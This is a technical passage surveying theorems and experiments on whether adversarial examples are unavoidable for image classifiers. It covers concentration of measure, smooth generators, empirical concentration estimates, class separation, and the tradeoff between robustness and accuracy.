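A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that higher resolution alone does not make pictures harder to protect. They started with MNIST, a standard set of grey pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and enlarged the pictures by replacing every pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. They proved that every MNIST classifier is vulnerable at an ℓ2 budget of ε with probability at least p exactly when every classifier of the enlarged pictures is vulnerable at a budget of bε with probability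 at least p.

The proof turns a classifier for either size into a classifier for the other. A large-picture classifier can classify a small picture if the picture is enlarged first. Enlarging turns an attacker's change of size ε into a change of size bε, because each altered pixel appears b² times and √(b²) = b. So if the large-picture classifier withstands changes of size bε, the small-picture classifier built from it withstands changes of size ε. In the other direction, a small-picture classifier can classify a large picture after each block is averaged, which reduces a change of size bε to at most ε.

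The ℓ2 length of the picture also grows by a factor of b, so the attacker needs the same change relative to the picture. In the cube theorem, the extra dimensions shrink the exponential term at the enlarged budget, but the pixels in each block match, which raises U (to infinity, if they are exact copies). The effect of dimension therefore depends on how the data are distributed.

Classifiers trained in the ordinary way instead became much easier to fool as the pictures grew. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since a more robust classifier for the larger pictures must exist if one exists for the small pictures. The results followed the theorem when they used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures. The classifier for pictures 56 pixels wide withstood about twice as much change as the 28-pixel classifier, and the 112-pixel classifier withstood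 about twice as much as the 56-pixel one. Each was robust up to a threshold and then failed abruptly. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these classifiers are close to the best possible. The doubling alone can't show that, because classifiers that all reached, for example, a third of the best possible robustness would double in the same way.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56-pixel digits, which have 3,136 numbers per picture, with CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs with 3,072. Both sets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of photographs, which should give CIFAR-10 a lower U. That is plausible, but they did not measure U for either set, and photographs may instead be harder to learn.

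*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* calls the question in its title "ill-posed". Every task has some limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure. The paper speculates that the limits for complex pictures are worse than intuition suggests, and acknowledges that nobody can know the exact distribution of real pictures.

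### Pictures from a smooth generator

The density bound fails for pictures that lie on a thin surface, so another approach is to assume something about how the pictures arise. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that the pictures come from a *generator*, a function that turns a list of d random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The numbers are drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Image-generating neural networks work this way, often with d around 100, far below the number of pixels.

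The generator also has to be smooth. In the simplest version, moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no label covers more than half of the generated pictures, the share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

The proof applies the earlier bell-curve argument to the latent space. Latent vectors whose pictures have a label other than "cat" hold at least half the probability, so a short step from most cat vectors leads to one of them. Because the map from latent vectors to pictures is smooth, this step changes the picture only slightly. The argument holds even if the set of pictures has zero volume and the classifier is perfect.

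With η = 2L, the formula gives 83 per cent. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. If the pictures are scaled so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, that length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is 20 per cent of a typical picture's length when d = 100, and 2 per cent when d = 10,000. So the generator must be smooth and have many latent dimensions for the theorem to show that small changes are enough.

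More classes make the attack easier. When classes are equally common, the theorem limits the average distance in latent space to a point with a different label to 0.80 for two classes, 0.47 for ten and 0.28 for a thousand. One change can also fool several classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5 per cent of pictures and neither gives any label to more than 45 per cent, a single change of size 2L alters the labels given by both classifiers for at least 73 per cent of pictures.

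The nearby picture in this theorem is always one that the generator could produce. An attacker who may make any change never needs a larger change than one limited to such pictures, and in practice often needs a much smaller one. Fawzi and colleagues show how to narrow this gap by first replacing the classifier's input with the nearest generated picture. The resulting classifier withstands arbitrary changes at least half as large as those it withstands among generated pictures.

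Fawzi and colleagues compared their limits with trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained a generator with d = 100 on each set and estimated its smoothness from 100 latent vectors, so the limits are approximate. The table shows how large a change is enough to alter the labels of a quarter of the pictures, as a fraction of a typical picture's length.

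| Data and training | Theoretical limit | Measured, generated pictures only | Measured, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary training | 0.36 | 0.031 to 0.033 | 0.0039 to 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.0048 to 0.0059 | 0.00020 to 0.00023 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The theorem allows a CIFAR-10 classifier 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one and more than 400 times as robust as the ordinary ones. Fawzi and colleagues think the limit on changes to pictures is loose and that better classifiers will come closer to it. Until someone proves a tighter limit or classifiers come closer to this one, the theorem does not explain why current classifiers fail at such small changes.

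The theorem covers every classifier, so it should apply to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues cautiously conclude that if small changes cannot fool people, natural pictures do not come from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions. For d = 100 latent dimensions, their limits on robustness are large enough to be consistent with human robustness.

The smoothness assumption is most doubtful between classes. A single smooth generator that makes both cats and trucks also makes a continuous series of pictures in between. If the real classes have a gap between them, a generator that reproduces the gap must jump across it. Fawzi and colleagues allow for jumps, but their upper bound on robustness is then at least as large as the jump. They also extend the result to generators that only approximate the real data, by adding to the bound the average distance generated pictures would have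 to move to match the real distribution. The bound is uninformative unless this distance is small.

### A condition on each class separately

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, puts a condition on the distribution of each class, without requiring one generator for all of them. Let μ be the distribution of the class and ν any other distribution. For some fixed number σ, the condition is

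W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(ν‖μ))

W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance one must move the probability to turn μ into ν. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much ν differs from μ. If ν is the class restricted to a part that holds a fraction β of it, KL equals ln(1/β). So the condition requires, for example, that one could move the whole class onto any 1 per cent of its members over a root-mean-square distance of at most σ · √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03σ.

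Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of cats wrong, and another 1 per cent are safe, meaning that they are farther than ε from every error. Moving the errors onto the whole class takes at most 3.03σ, and moving the whole class onto the safe cats takes at most another 3.03σ. The safe cats are therefore within 6.07σ of the errors, so ε must be less than 6.07σ. With a larger budget, fewer than 1 per cent of cats can be safe. In general, if the error rate on the class is β and ε₀ = σ · √(2 ln(1/β)), the safe share at any budget ε above ε₀ is at most

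exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²))

Many distributions meet the condition. A bell-curve distribution meets it with σ equal to its standard deviation in the direction where it varies most. A uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1 meets it with σ = 1/√(n − 1). For this sphere in 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1 per cent, the theorem guarantees that 99 per cent of points lie within 0.27 of an error; the exact value is 0.21. If a distribution meets the condition, so does its image under a smooth function, with σ multiplied by the function's constant L. For example, the uniform distribution on the unit cube is the image of a bell-curve distribution under a smooth function, and it has σ = 0.4.

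The dark pictures from earlier, which filled 90 per cent of each number's range, also meet the condition, with σ = 0.36. The brightness classifier mislabels a dark picture with a probability of about 10^(−26), too small for any test to detect. Yet even this error rate implies that under 2 per cent of dark pictures are safe at ε = 5, where the density bound gives no information.

Dohmatob is only partly right to present the earlier theorems as special cases of this one. The new theorem requires a classifier that makes errors on the class, because ε₀ is infinite when the error rate is zero. The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues and of Fawzi and colleagues do not require this.

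Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version, in which the necessary change shrinks by a further factor of √n. This version is false. Take bell-curve data with σ = 1 and a classifier that errs whenever the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1 per cent of inputs. An attacker who may change every number by ε can still raise the first number only by ε, and needs a budget of 4.65 to reach an error from 99 per cent of inputs, whatever n is. For n = 10,000, the ℓ∞ version would put the budget at 0.06. (The proof reverses an inequality between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances.)

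Dohmatob attacked an MNIST network that had 98 per cent standard accuracy, using ℓ∞ perturbations. Its accuracy fell slowly as the perturbation budget grew and then collapsed, which Dohmatob takes as a sign that the theorems may hold more generally than has been proved. But the collapse of one network trained in the ordinary way does not show that every classifier must collapse. A stronger claim, that robustness is "impossible in general!", appears in slides for the talk on the published version, Dohmatob (2019), *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*.

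Some ordinary-looking data fails the condition for every σ. One example is a class made up of two separate clumps, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, with no intermediate pictures. Moving a small share δ of the probability across a gap of width D gives a W₂ of D√δ, but the right-hand side is only about 2σδ, which is smaller when δ is small enough. A classifier could then misclassify every crossed seven while the plain sevens remained far from any error.

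A class can also meet the condition with a σ so large that the theorem is useless, because σ is at least as large as the class's standard deviation in any direction. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and overall brightness varies across the class with a standard deviation of 0.2. Raising every number by 0.2 is an ℓ2 change of 11, so σ is at least 11. With a 1 per cent error rate, the theorem then guarantees only that 99 per cent of the class lies within about 67 of an error, but opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart.

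## Whether real images are that spread out

The concentration theorems apply to photographs only if every sizeable set of photographs expands quickly. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, but researchers can test this condition on a sample. Suppose a set holds 5 per cent of all photographs and its ε-expansion holds only 6 per cent. A classifier could then make all its errors inside that set and still have a robust accuracy of 94 per cent, so concentration would not explain why real classifiers do much worse.

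### Searching for the set that expands least

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a method. They fix an error rate and a budget, then look for a set that contains at least that share of the sample pictures but, when expanded by the budget, contains as few of them as possible. They must limit the search to simple shapes, because otherwise the set could consist of isolated points, each matching one picture, for 5 per cent of the sample. Expanding those points might take in hardly any other sample pictures, but the original set would contain practically no new pictures.

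For ℓ∞ budgets, each candidate set is everything outside a number of boxes; for ℓ2 budgets, each is a union of balls. The paper proves that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of shapes and the sample size grow together, provided the search always finds the best set. Such a search is impractical, so for the boxes Mahloujifar and colleagues instead group the most crowded sample images into clusters, draw a box around each cluster, and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. This keeps the error region away from places where expanding it would take in many images. They then measure the region and its expansion on separate test images.

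Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, search a simpler family of sets called *half-spaces*. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut, and expanding it gives another half-space, whose size is easy to calculate. They try cuts across the directions in which the pictures vary most.

A made-up example shows why such a cut can expand slowly. Suppose a classifier mislabels only the brightest 5 per cent of pictures, and average brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise a picture's average brightness by at most 0.031. The expanded error region then covers only 6.8 per cent of pictures.

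Prescott and colleagues checked their method on artificial data with a known exact answer. Each input had 784 independent, normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the set had to hold half the data, and the ℓ∞ budget was 1. The smallest possible expansion covers 84.13 per cent of the data, and the half-space search found one that covered 84.18 per cent. Every set the box search found expanded to cover all the data.

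The table gives the share of test pictures in the best set found, before and after expansion. The last column gives the error rate of a leading trained model of the time, before and during an attack.

| Data and budget | Boxes or balls (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.25% → 1.75% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 5.22% → 6.28% | 12.70% → 52.96% |
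| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | not tested | 1.00% → 20.00% |

Here, the box search on CIFAR-10 started from a large set to match the trained model's error rate. When it started from a set covering 5.94 per cent of the images, the expanded set covered 18.13 per cent. The half-space search reduced the expanded set to about 6.3 per cent, so concentration does not rule out a robust accuracy of nearly 94 per cent for a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate.

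Some sets of real images expand far more slowly than sets in an evenly filled cube. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a union of balls that contained 5.12 per cent of the images, and 6.56 per cent after it was expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 0.98. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, any set of that size would grow to at least 79 per cent.

### What such a search can prove

If a search finds a slowly expanding set, then, up to sampling error, concentration does not rule out a certain level of robustness. A failed search is inconclusive, because it may have missed a better set or one may exist outside the family searched. In 2019 the MNIST model seemed close to the limit, since its 10.70 per cent was not much more than the apparent limit of 8.28 per cent. Two years later the half-space search found a set whose expansion covered only 1.75 per cent.

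The estimates also do not show that anyone can train such a classifier. The classifier in the argument gives the true label everywhere outside the chosen set, so building it requires already knowing the true labels. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether a learning algorithm could find it. The estimates use the error-region definition, so they also give no information about how close the classes are to each other.

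Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are fragile on these datasets. The evidence supports this well for MNIST and CIFAR-10, though both consist of very small images.

### Taking the labels into account

The concentration estimate ignores labels, so assigning them at random would leave it unchanged, even though the task would become impossible to learn. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that the estimate therefore allows errors where a classifier is unlikely to make them. For data in two equal Gaussian clusters, one per class, the set that expands least is a half-space on the side of one cluster farthest from the other. Any sensible classifier labels those points correctly and makes its errors between the clusters.

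Zhang and Evans exclude such sets by requiring the error region to contain ambiguous pictures. They use a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which several people labelled each picture. A picture's *label uncertainty* is 1, minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. If 60 per cent call an official cat a cat and 30 per cent call it a dog, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. Label uncertainty averages below 0.1 over all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the pictures that leading robust models misclassify. Zhang and Evans therefore search only sets with an average of at least 0.17.

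With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a classifier that mislabels 8 per cent of unperturbed images can have a robust accuracy of at most 92 per cent, because those images also count as robust errors. Concentration lowers the estimated limit to 90 per cent, and the uncertainty requirement lowers it to about 82 per cent. The best trained model at the time reached 66 per cent. Ambiguous images explain more of the shortfall than concentration does, but 16 percentage points remain unexplained. The gap may be larger, because the search may have missed sets that expand more slowly, which would raise the limit.

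Leaving ambiguous pictures unclassified improves robust accuracy only a little. When a robust model abstained on the most ambiguous 2 per cent of test pictures, its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5 to 60.4 per cent.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use labels differently, by pairing pictures from two classes. If a cat picture and a dog picture are at most 2ε apart, a picture halfway between them is within ε of both. Whatever label the classifier gives that picture, the attack succeeds on the cat or the dog. If 100 cats and 100 dogs contain ten such pairs with no picture in common, at least 10 of the 200 pictures are misclassified or vulnerable, so robust accuracy is at most 95 per cent. The best bound of this kind is exact if any classifier is allowed. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*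 (2020) also uses optimal transport to derive formulas for the lowest possible error under attack.

This bound applies even to perfect classifiers, unlike the concentration estimates, but Prescott and colleagues report that it is close to zero for ℓ∞ attacks on image collections. Pictures from different classes in these samples are evidently too far apart to form many pairs. A larger sample might contain closer pairs, so a bound of zero on a sample does not prove that a robust classifier exists for all pictures.

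### Localization and separation

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer is that at least one class must be localized, or every class if all are equally common. (They call localized data "concentrated", which is not the same property as concentration of measure.)

Pal and colleagues scale the pictures to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of cats under every ℓ2 change up to ε. Each of these cats must lie at least ε inside the region labelled "cat". Pal and colleagues then use the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on how much a set's volume grows when the set expands, to show that cutting a layer of thickness ε from any region in the n-dimensional unit ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume, which is no more than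 e^(−nε). With ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the remaining part has less than 1 in 10^140 of the region's volume, yet it contains 99 per cent of cats.

The proof relies mainly on Pal and colleagues' assumption that no allowed change can push a picture out of the unit ball. All the pictures therefore lie in a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. Every class is then localized at this rate, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem adds only that the cats fill a tiny part of the region labelled "cat", as well as of the whole ball.

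The cube theorem gives a similar condition without this assumption. If a robust classifier labels at most half of the cube "cat", nearly all cat images must lie more than ε from any point with another label. The theorem limits the volume of that region. For a typical change of 0.01 per number, the limit is 11 per cent of the cube at 32 by 32 pixels but only about 1 part in 10^67 at 400 by 400. Robustness therefore requires localization, but only a little when both the pictures and the budget are small.

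Localization isn't sufficient for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are also separated. Suppose each class has a core set that holds 99 per cent of it, and at most 2 per cent of any class lies within 2ε of another class's core. The classifier answers "cat" for every picture that is within ε of the cat core and more than ε from every other core. If a picture in the cat core is more than 2ε from every other core, then after a change of at most ε it still meets both conditions, and the answer is still "cat". The classifier can therefore fail only on the 1 per cent of pictures outside their class's core and the at most 2 per cent near another core, which is at most 3 per cent in total.

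The second proof does not use the volume of the cores, so separation alone is enough. Volume matters indirectly, because sets that are far apart in high dimension cannot all be large. The proof also assumes that the designer knows the cores, and it gives no general way to learn them from examples.

Pal and colleagues illustrate the result with two classes on a sphere. The first class surrounds a fixed point, with distances from it spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so the class gets denser towards that point. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly, and in high dimension almost all of it is far from the fixed point. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier that makes a flat cut along the edge of the first class withstands changes of 0.01 on about 95 per cent of inputs. The earlier theorem for the sphere gives no information here because the density of the first class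 has no upper limit.

### How localized photographs are

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of real image classes at several resolutions by shrinking large pictures, which keeps the content the same while n changes. They used three collections, VegSeed (4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (17,411 pictures by ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator).

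For each class they drew a box around all the sample pictures, with its sides along the directions in which the pictures vary most and least. They report a rate λ such that the box has volume e^(−λn). The geometric mean of the box's sides is then e^(−λ) times the side of the unit cube. The table gives the rate averaged over classes and the rate for each collection as a whole.

| Collection | Classes, 32×32 | Classes, 96×96 | Whole collection, 32×32 | Whole collection, 96×96 |
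|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the average side falls from 45 per cent of the full range to 5 per cent, so the volume shrinks faster than exponentially. Most of this localization applies to the whole collection, not just to single classes, probably because neighbouring pixels are similar in nearly all pictures and become more similar as resolution rises.

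At these rates, the cube theorem gives no guarantee for changes as small as those that fool real networks. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λn) has a density bound U of at least e^(λn), so the theorem gives a positive probability only if the mean squared change per number is above roughly λ/π. With λ = 0.80, that threshold is 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the brightness range, enough to turn any picture grey. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put the mean squared changes that fool real networks between about 0.000001 and 0.0001.

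The box method has serious weaknesses. The box has zero volume unless there are more samples than dimensions, and a 96-by-96 colour picture has 27,648 dimensions. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 variants of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device and do not claim that the variants represent the true class. In many directions, the width of the box may reflect these operations more than the natural variety of the seeds.

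Having barely more samples than dimensions also makes the box too narrow. Even for independent samples spread evenly over the cube, random-matrix theory suggests that λ would appear to rise by roughly 0.4 between 32×32 and 96×96 with 30,000 samples. The measured rises are between 1.4 and 2.1, so this explains only part of them. The classes may also be less localized than they seem, because new pictures could fall outside the box, or more localized, because much of the box may be empty.

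None of this is likely to make the cube theorem apply to real images. At a mean squared change of one in ten thousand, λ would have to be below about 0.0003, so an estimate of 0.80 could be a thousand times too high without changing the conclusion.

Real classes therefore seem to meet the necessary condition for robustness easily, but it is much less clear whether they are separated enough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check for real images. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, likewise found no standard way to measure separation in a given dataset.

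### Higher resolution and the size of an attack

Since the theorem gives no prediction for these pictures, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked trained networks to see what happens as resolution rises. They took four network designs and trained four versions of each, one with no defence, one with adversarial training, one with JPEG compression of the input, and one with a denoising step. Repeating this for four resolutions and three image collections made 192 networks. The attack follows the gradient in small steps until the label changes. For each network, they report the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly.

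This number falls as resolution rises, even for the most robust network at each resolution. That network was adversarially trained in every case except ResynthDB at 400×400. The table gives the results for the lowest and highest resolutions. The ℓ2 length is the square root of the product of n and the mean squared change, where n rises from 12,288 to 480,000.

| Collection | Mean squared change, 64×64 → 400×400 | Typical change in levels of 255 | Total ℓ2 length |
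|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 → 0.0000432 | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000315 → 0.0000566 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 → 0.0000033 | 2.2 → 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 |

The mean squared change falls by a factor of about 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB. But the number of pixels rises by a factor of 39, so the total length of the attack increases in all three collections, though for VegSeed it dips to 2.2 at 128×128 along the way. The networks become easier to fool when the change is measured per pixel, but harder when it is measured by total ℓ2 length.

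Change per pixel is a better measure than total length of whether a person would notice an attack. The same slight grey tint is equally visible in two versions of a photograph shown at the same size, although its ℓ2 length is 6.25 times as large in the 400-pixel version. Total length is the natural unit for the cube theorem. If U stayed fixed as n grew, the theorem would cap the total length needed to fool a network, and the mean squared change needed could fall by a factor of 39. If the extra pixels were exact copies, as in the enlarged MNIST digits, the best possible classifier would withstand the same mean squared change at every resolution. The measured falls lie between these two cases.

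Even when measured per pixel, robustness does not have to fall as resolution rises. As with the enlarged digits, a classifier for 256-by-256 pictures could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a 64-by-64 network. The combination would be at least as robust per pixel as the smaller network is on the averaged pictures. On VegSeed, the best 64-by-64 network withstood about nine times the mean squared change that defeated the best 256-by-256 one. Unless the attack on the smaller network missed much smaller changes that would have defeated it, the weakness at high resolution comes from how the networks learn and not from a limit on all classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

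They also tested attacks that force a particular wrong label. On average these needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an attack that accepts any wrong label. They prove that if every label covers at least 1 per cent of the cube, forcing a particular label adds at most about 1.2 to the ℓ2 length of the change, whatever n is. But this theorem needs a density bound, so it is as uninformative for these pictures as the cube theorem.

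The drawback of averaging pixels is that it removes fine detail. The higher-resolution networks were generally more accurate on unaltered pictures, and fine detail may be much of what distinguishes one generator's pictures from another's in ResynthDB.

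## When the features that give accuracy are the fragile ones

Averaging pixels can improve robustness but reduce accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such tradeoffs may be unavoidable. Their argument relies on features that are informative but easy to alter, rather than on concentration of measure, and they prove it for one artificial distribution.

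### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95 per cent of the time.

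An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 cannot change the sign of x₁, but can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves their means from 0.03y to −0.03y, where they would be for the other label. The average now has the right sign only 0.13 per cent of the time, while the classifier that uses x₁ is still right 95 per cent of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p).

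In the proof, an input is in *conflict* if x₁ has the sign of one label and the weak features are drawn from the bell curves of the other. Let v be the probability that the classifier follows x₁ when there is a conflict, and u the probability that it contradicts both x₁ and the weak features when there is none. Before the attack, the weak features are always drawn from the curves of the true label, so a conflict occurs exactly when x₁ is wrong. The error rate is therefore pu + (1 − p)v, which is at most δ.

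After the attack, the weak features follow the curves of the wrong label. If x₁ is right, there is now a conflict, and the classifier is correct with probability v. If x₁ is wrong, everything points to the wrong label, and the classifier is correct with probability u. Its accuracy under this attack is pv + (1 − p)u. Multiplying the earlier inequality by p/(1 − p) gives

pv + p²u/(1 − p) ≤ δ·p/(1 − p)

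Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the left side is at least as large as the accuracy under attack.

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, robust accuracy is at most 19 per cent. Conflicts make up 5 per cent of unaltered inputs, so a classifier with a 1 per cent error rate can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, x₁ is right and in conflict on 95 per cent of inputs, and following it in a fifth of those gives the correct answer on 19 per cent of all inputs. The limit on robust accuracy is 76 per cent when standard accuracy is 96 per cent, and 1.9 per cent when standard accuracy is 99.9 per cent.

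More data does not help, because the limit holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, with a slightly larger η, a standard method for training linear classifiers produces one with over 99 per cent standard accuracy and under 1 per cent robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the same method produces a classifier that relies on x₁ alone.

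The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition. An altered input looks just like an ordinary input of the other class whose x₁ happens to point to the wrong class, and the classifier would usually be right about that ordinary input.

### The budget has to reverse the weak features

The proof requires ε to be at least 2η, and the conclusion fails for smaller ε. When η = 0.03, the average of a million weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The table shows a good rule for each of three values of ε.

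| ℓ∞ budget | Rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Follow the average | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.045 | Follow the average if it is more than 0.0225 from zero, otherwise follow x₁ | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 0.06 | Follow x₁ | 95% | 95% |

At a budget of 0.045, the attacker can make the average uninformative by pushing it from 0.03 to −0.015, but cannot make it look like the average of the other class. The rule therefore detects the attack and falls back on x₁. At 0.06, the attacker can imitate the other class's average perfectly, and any rule with 99 per cent standard accuracy has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy. The most accurate rule and the most robust rule do not have to differ until the attacker can do this.

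Which features are fragile also depends on the distance measure. In the version with 10,000 weak features, x₁ is the fragile one under ℓ2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can change x₁ from 1 to −0.5, which defeats the classifier that uses only x₁. The same budget spread over the weak features lowers their average by 0.015, and a classifier that uses the average is still right 93 per cent of the time.

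The theorem concerns one family of distributions, so *From Approximation to Emergence* states that "there are distributions where" robustness reduces accuracy. Whether photographs resemble this family is an empirical question.

### Fragile features in real images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they used only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

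In their experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10, the loss grew with the budget. Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.2 per cent.

| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Adversarial training does not always reduce standard accuracy. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, it raised robust accuracy from 29 to 95 per cent and left standard accuracy at about 99.4 per cent.

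Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features in photographs carry real information. They slightly altered photographs so that a trained network gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those labels. The new network still learned to classify ordinary photographs, so the small changes must have contained useful features of the chosen class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical images too.

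Fragile features are probably not the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. When *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated ordinary training on such a set, the robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. The paper argues that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in the network's decision boundary rather than informative features. Removing those flaws need not reduce accuracy.

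### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture in Restricted ImageNet to the closest training picture with a different label. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet sorted into broad classes such as dogs and birds.

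| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

They left out a few images, such as duplicates with different labels and very noisy ones. In SVHN, they left out three of 73,257. The MNIST distance is even more than twice 0.3, the larger budget that other papers use.

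If all possible pictures of different classes were this far apart, some classifier would be perfectly accurate and robust at these budgets, for the same reason as in Pal and colleagues' theorem. Yang and colleagues' classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the closest possible picture. With the CIFAR-10 figures, a cat picture altered by the full budget is within 0.031 of a possible cat picture and at least 0.181 from every possible picture of another class. These distances also change smoothly, because moving an input changes each one by no more than the size of the move.

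The proof is sound, but it requires separation between all possible pictures of different classes, and the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that any close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

Tsipras and colleagues' distribution shows why distances in a sample are weak evidence. In a sample of 50,000 points from the version with 10,000 weak features, any two points with different labels are almost certainly more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, because that distance is the largest of about 10,000 random differences. This is over 30 times 2ε, which is 0.12. By this test the classes look far better separated than those of CIFAR-10, yet no classifier for this distribution has both standard and robust accuracy near 100 per cent.

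Yang and colleagues correctly object that this distribution is not separated, because its bell curves overlap, but the overlap would not be visible in a sample. They also point out that the theorem needs a budget of at least 2η, whereas usual budgets are far below the distances they measured. But η, the shift in the mean of a single weak feature, is 0.03 here and can be tiny even when the closest points are more than 4 apart. So their measurements rule out only the simplest reason for a trade-off, that these datasets contain many pictures from different classes within 2ε of each other.

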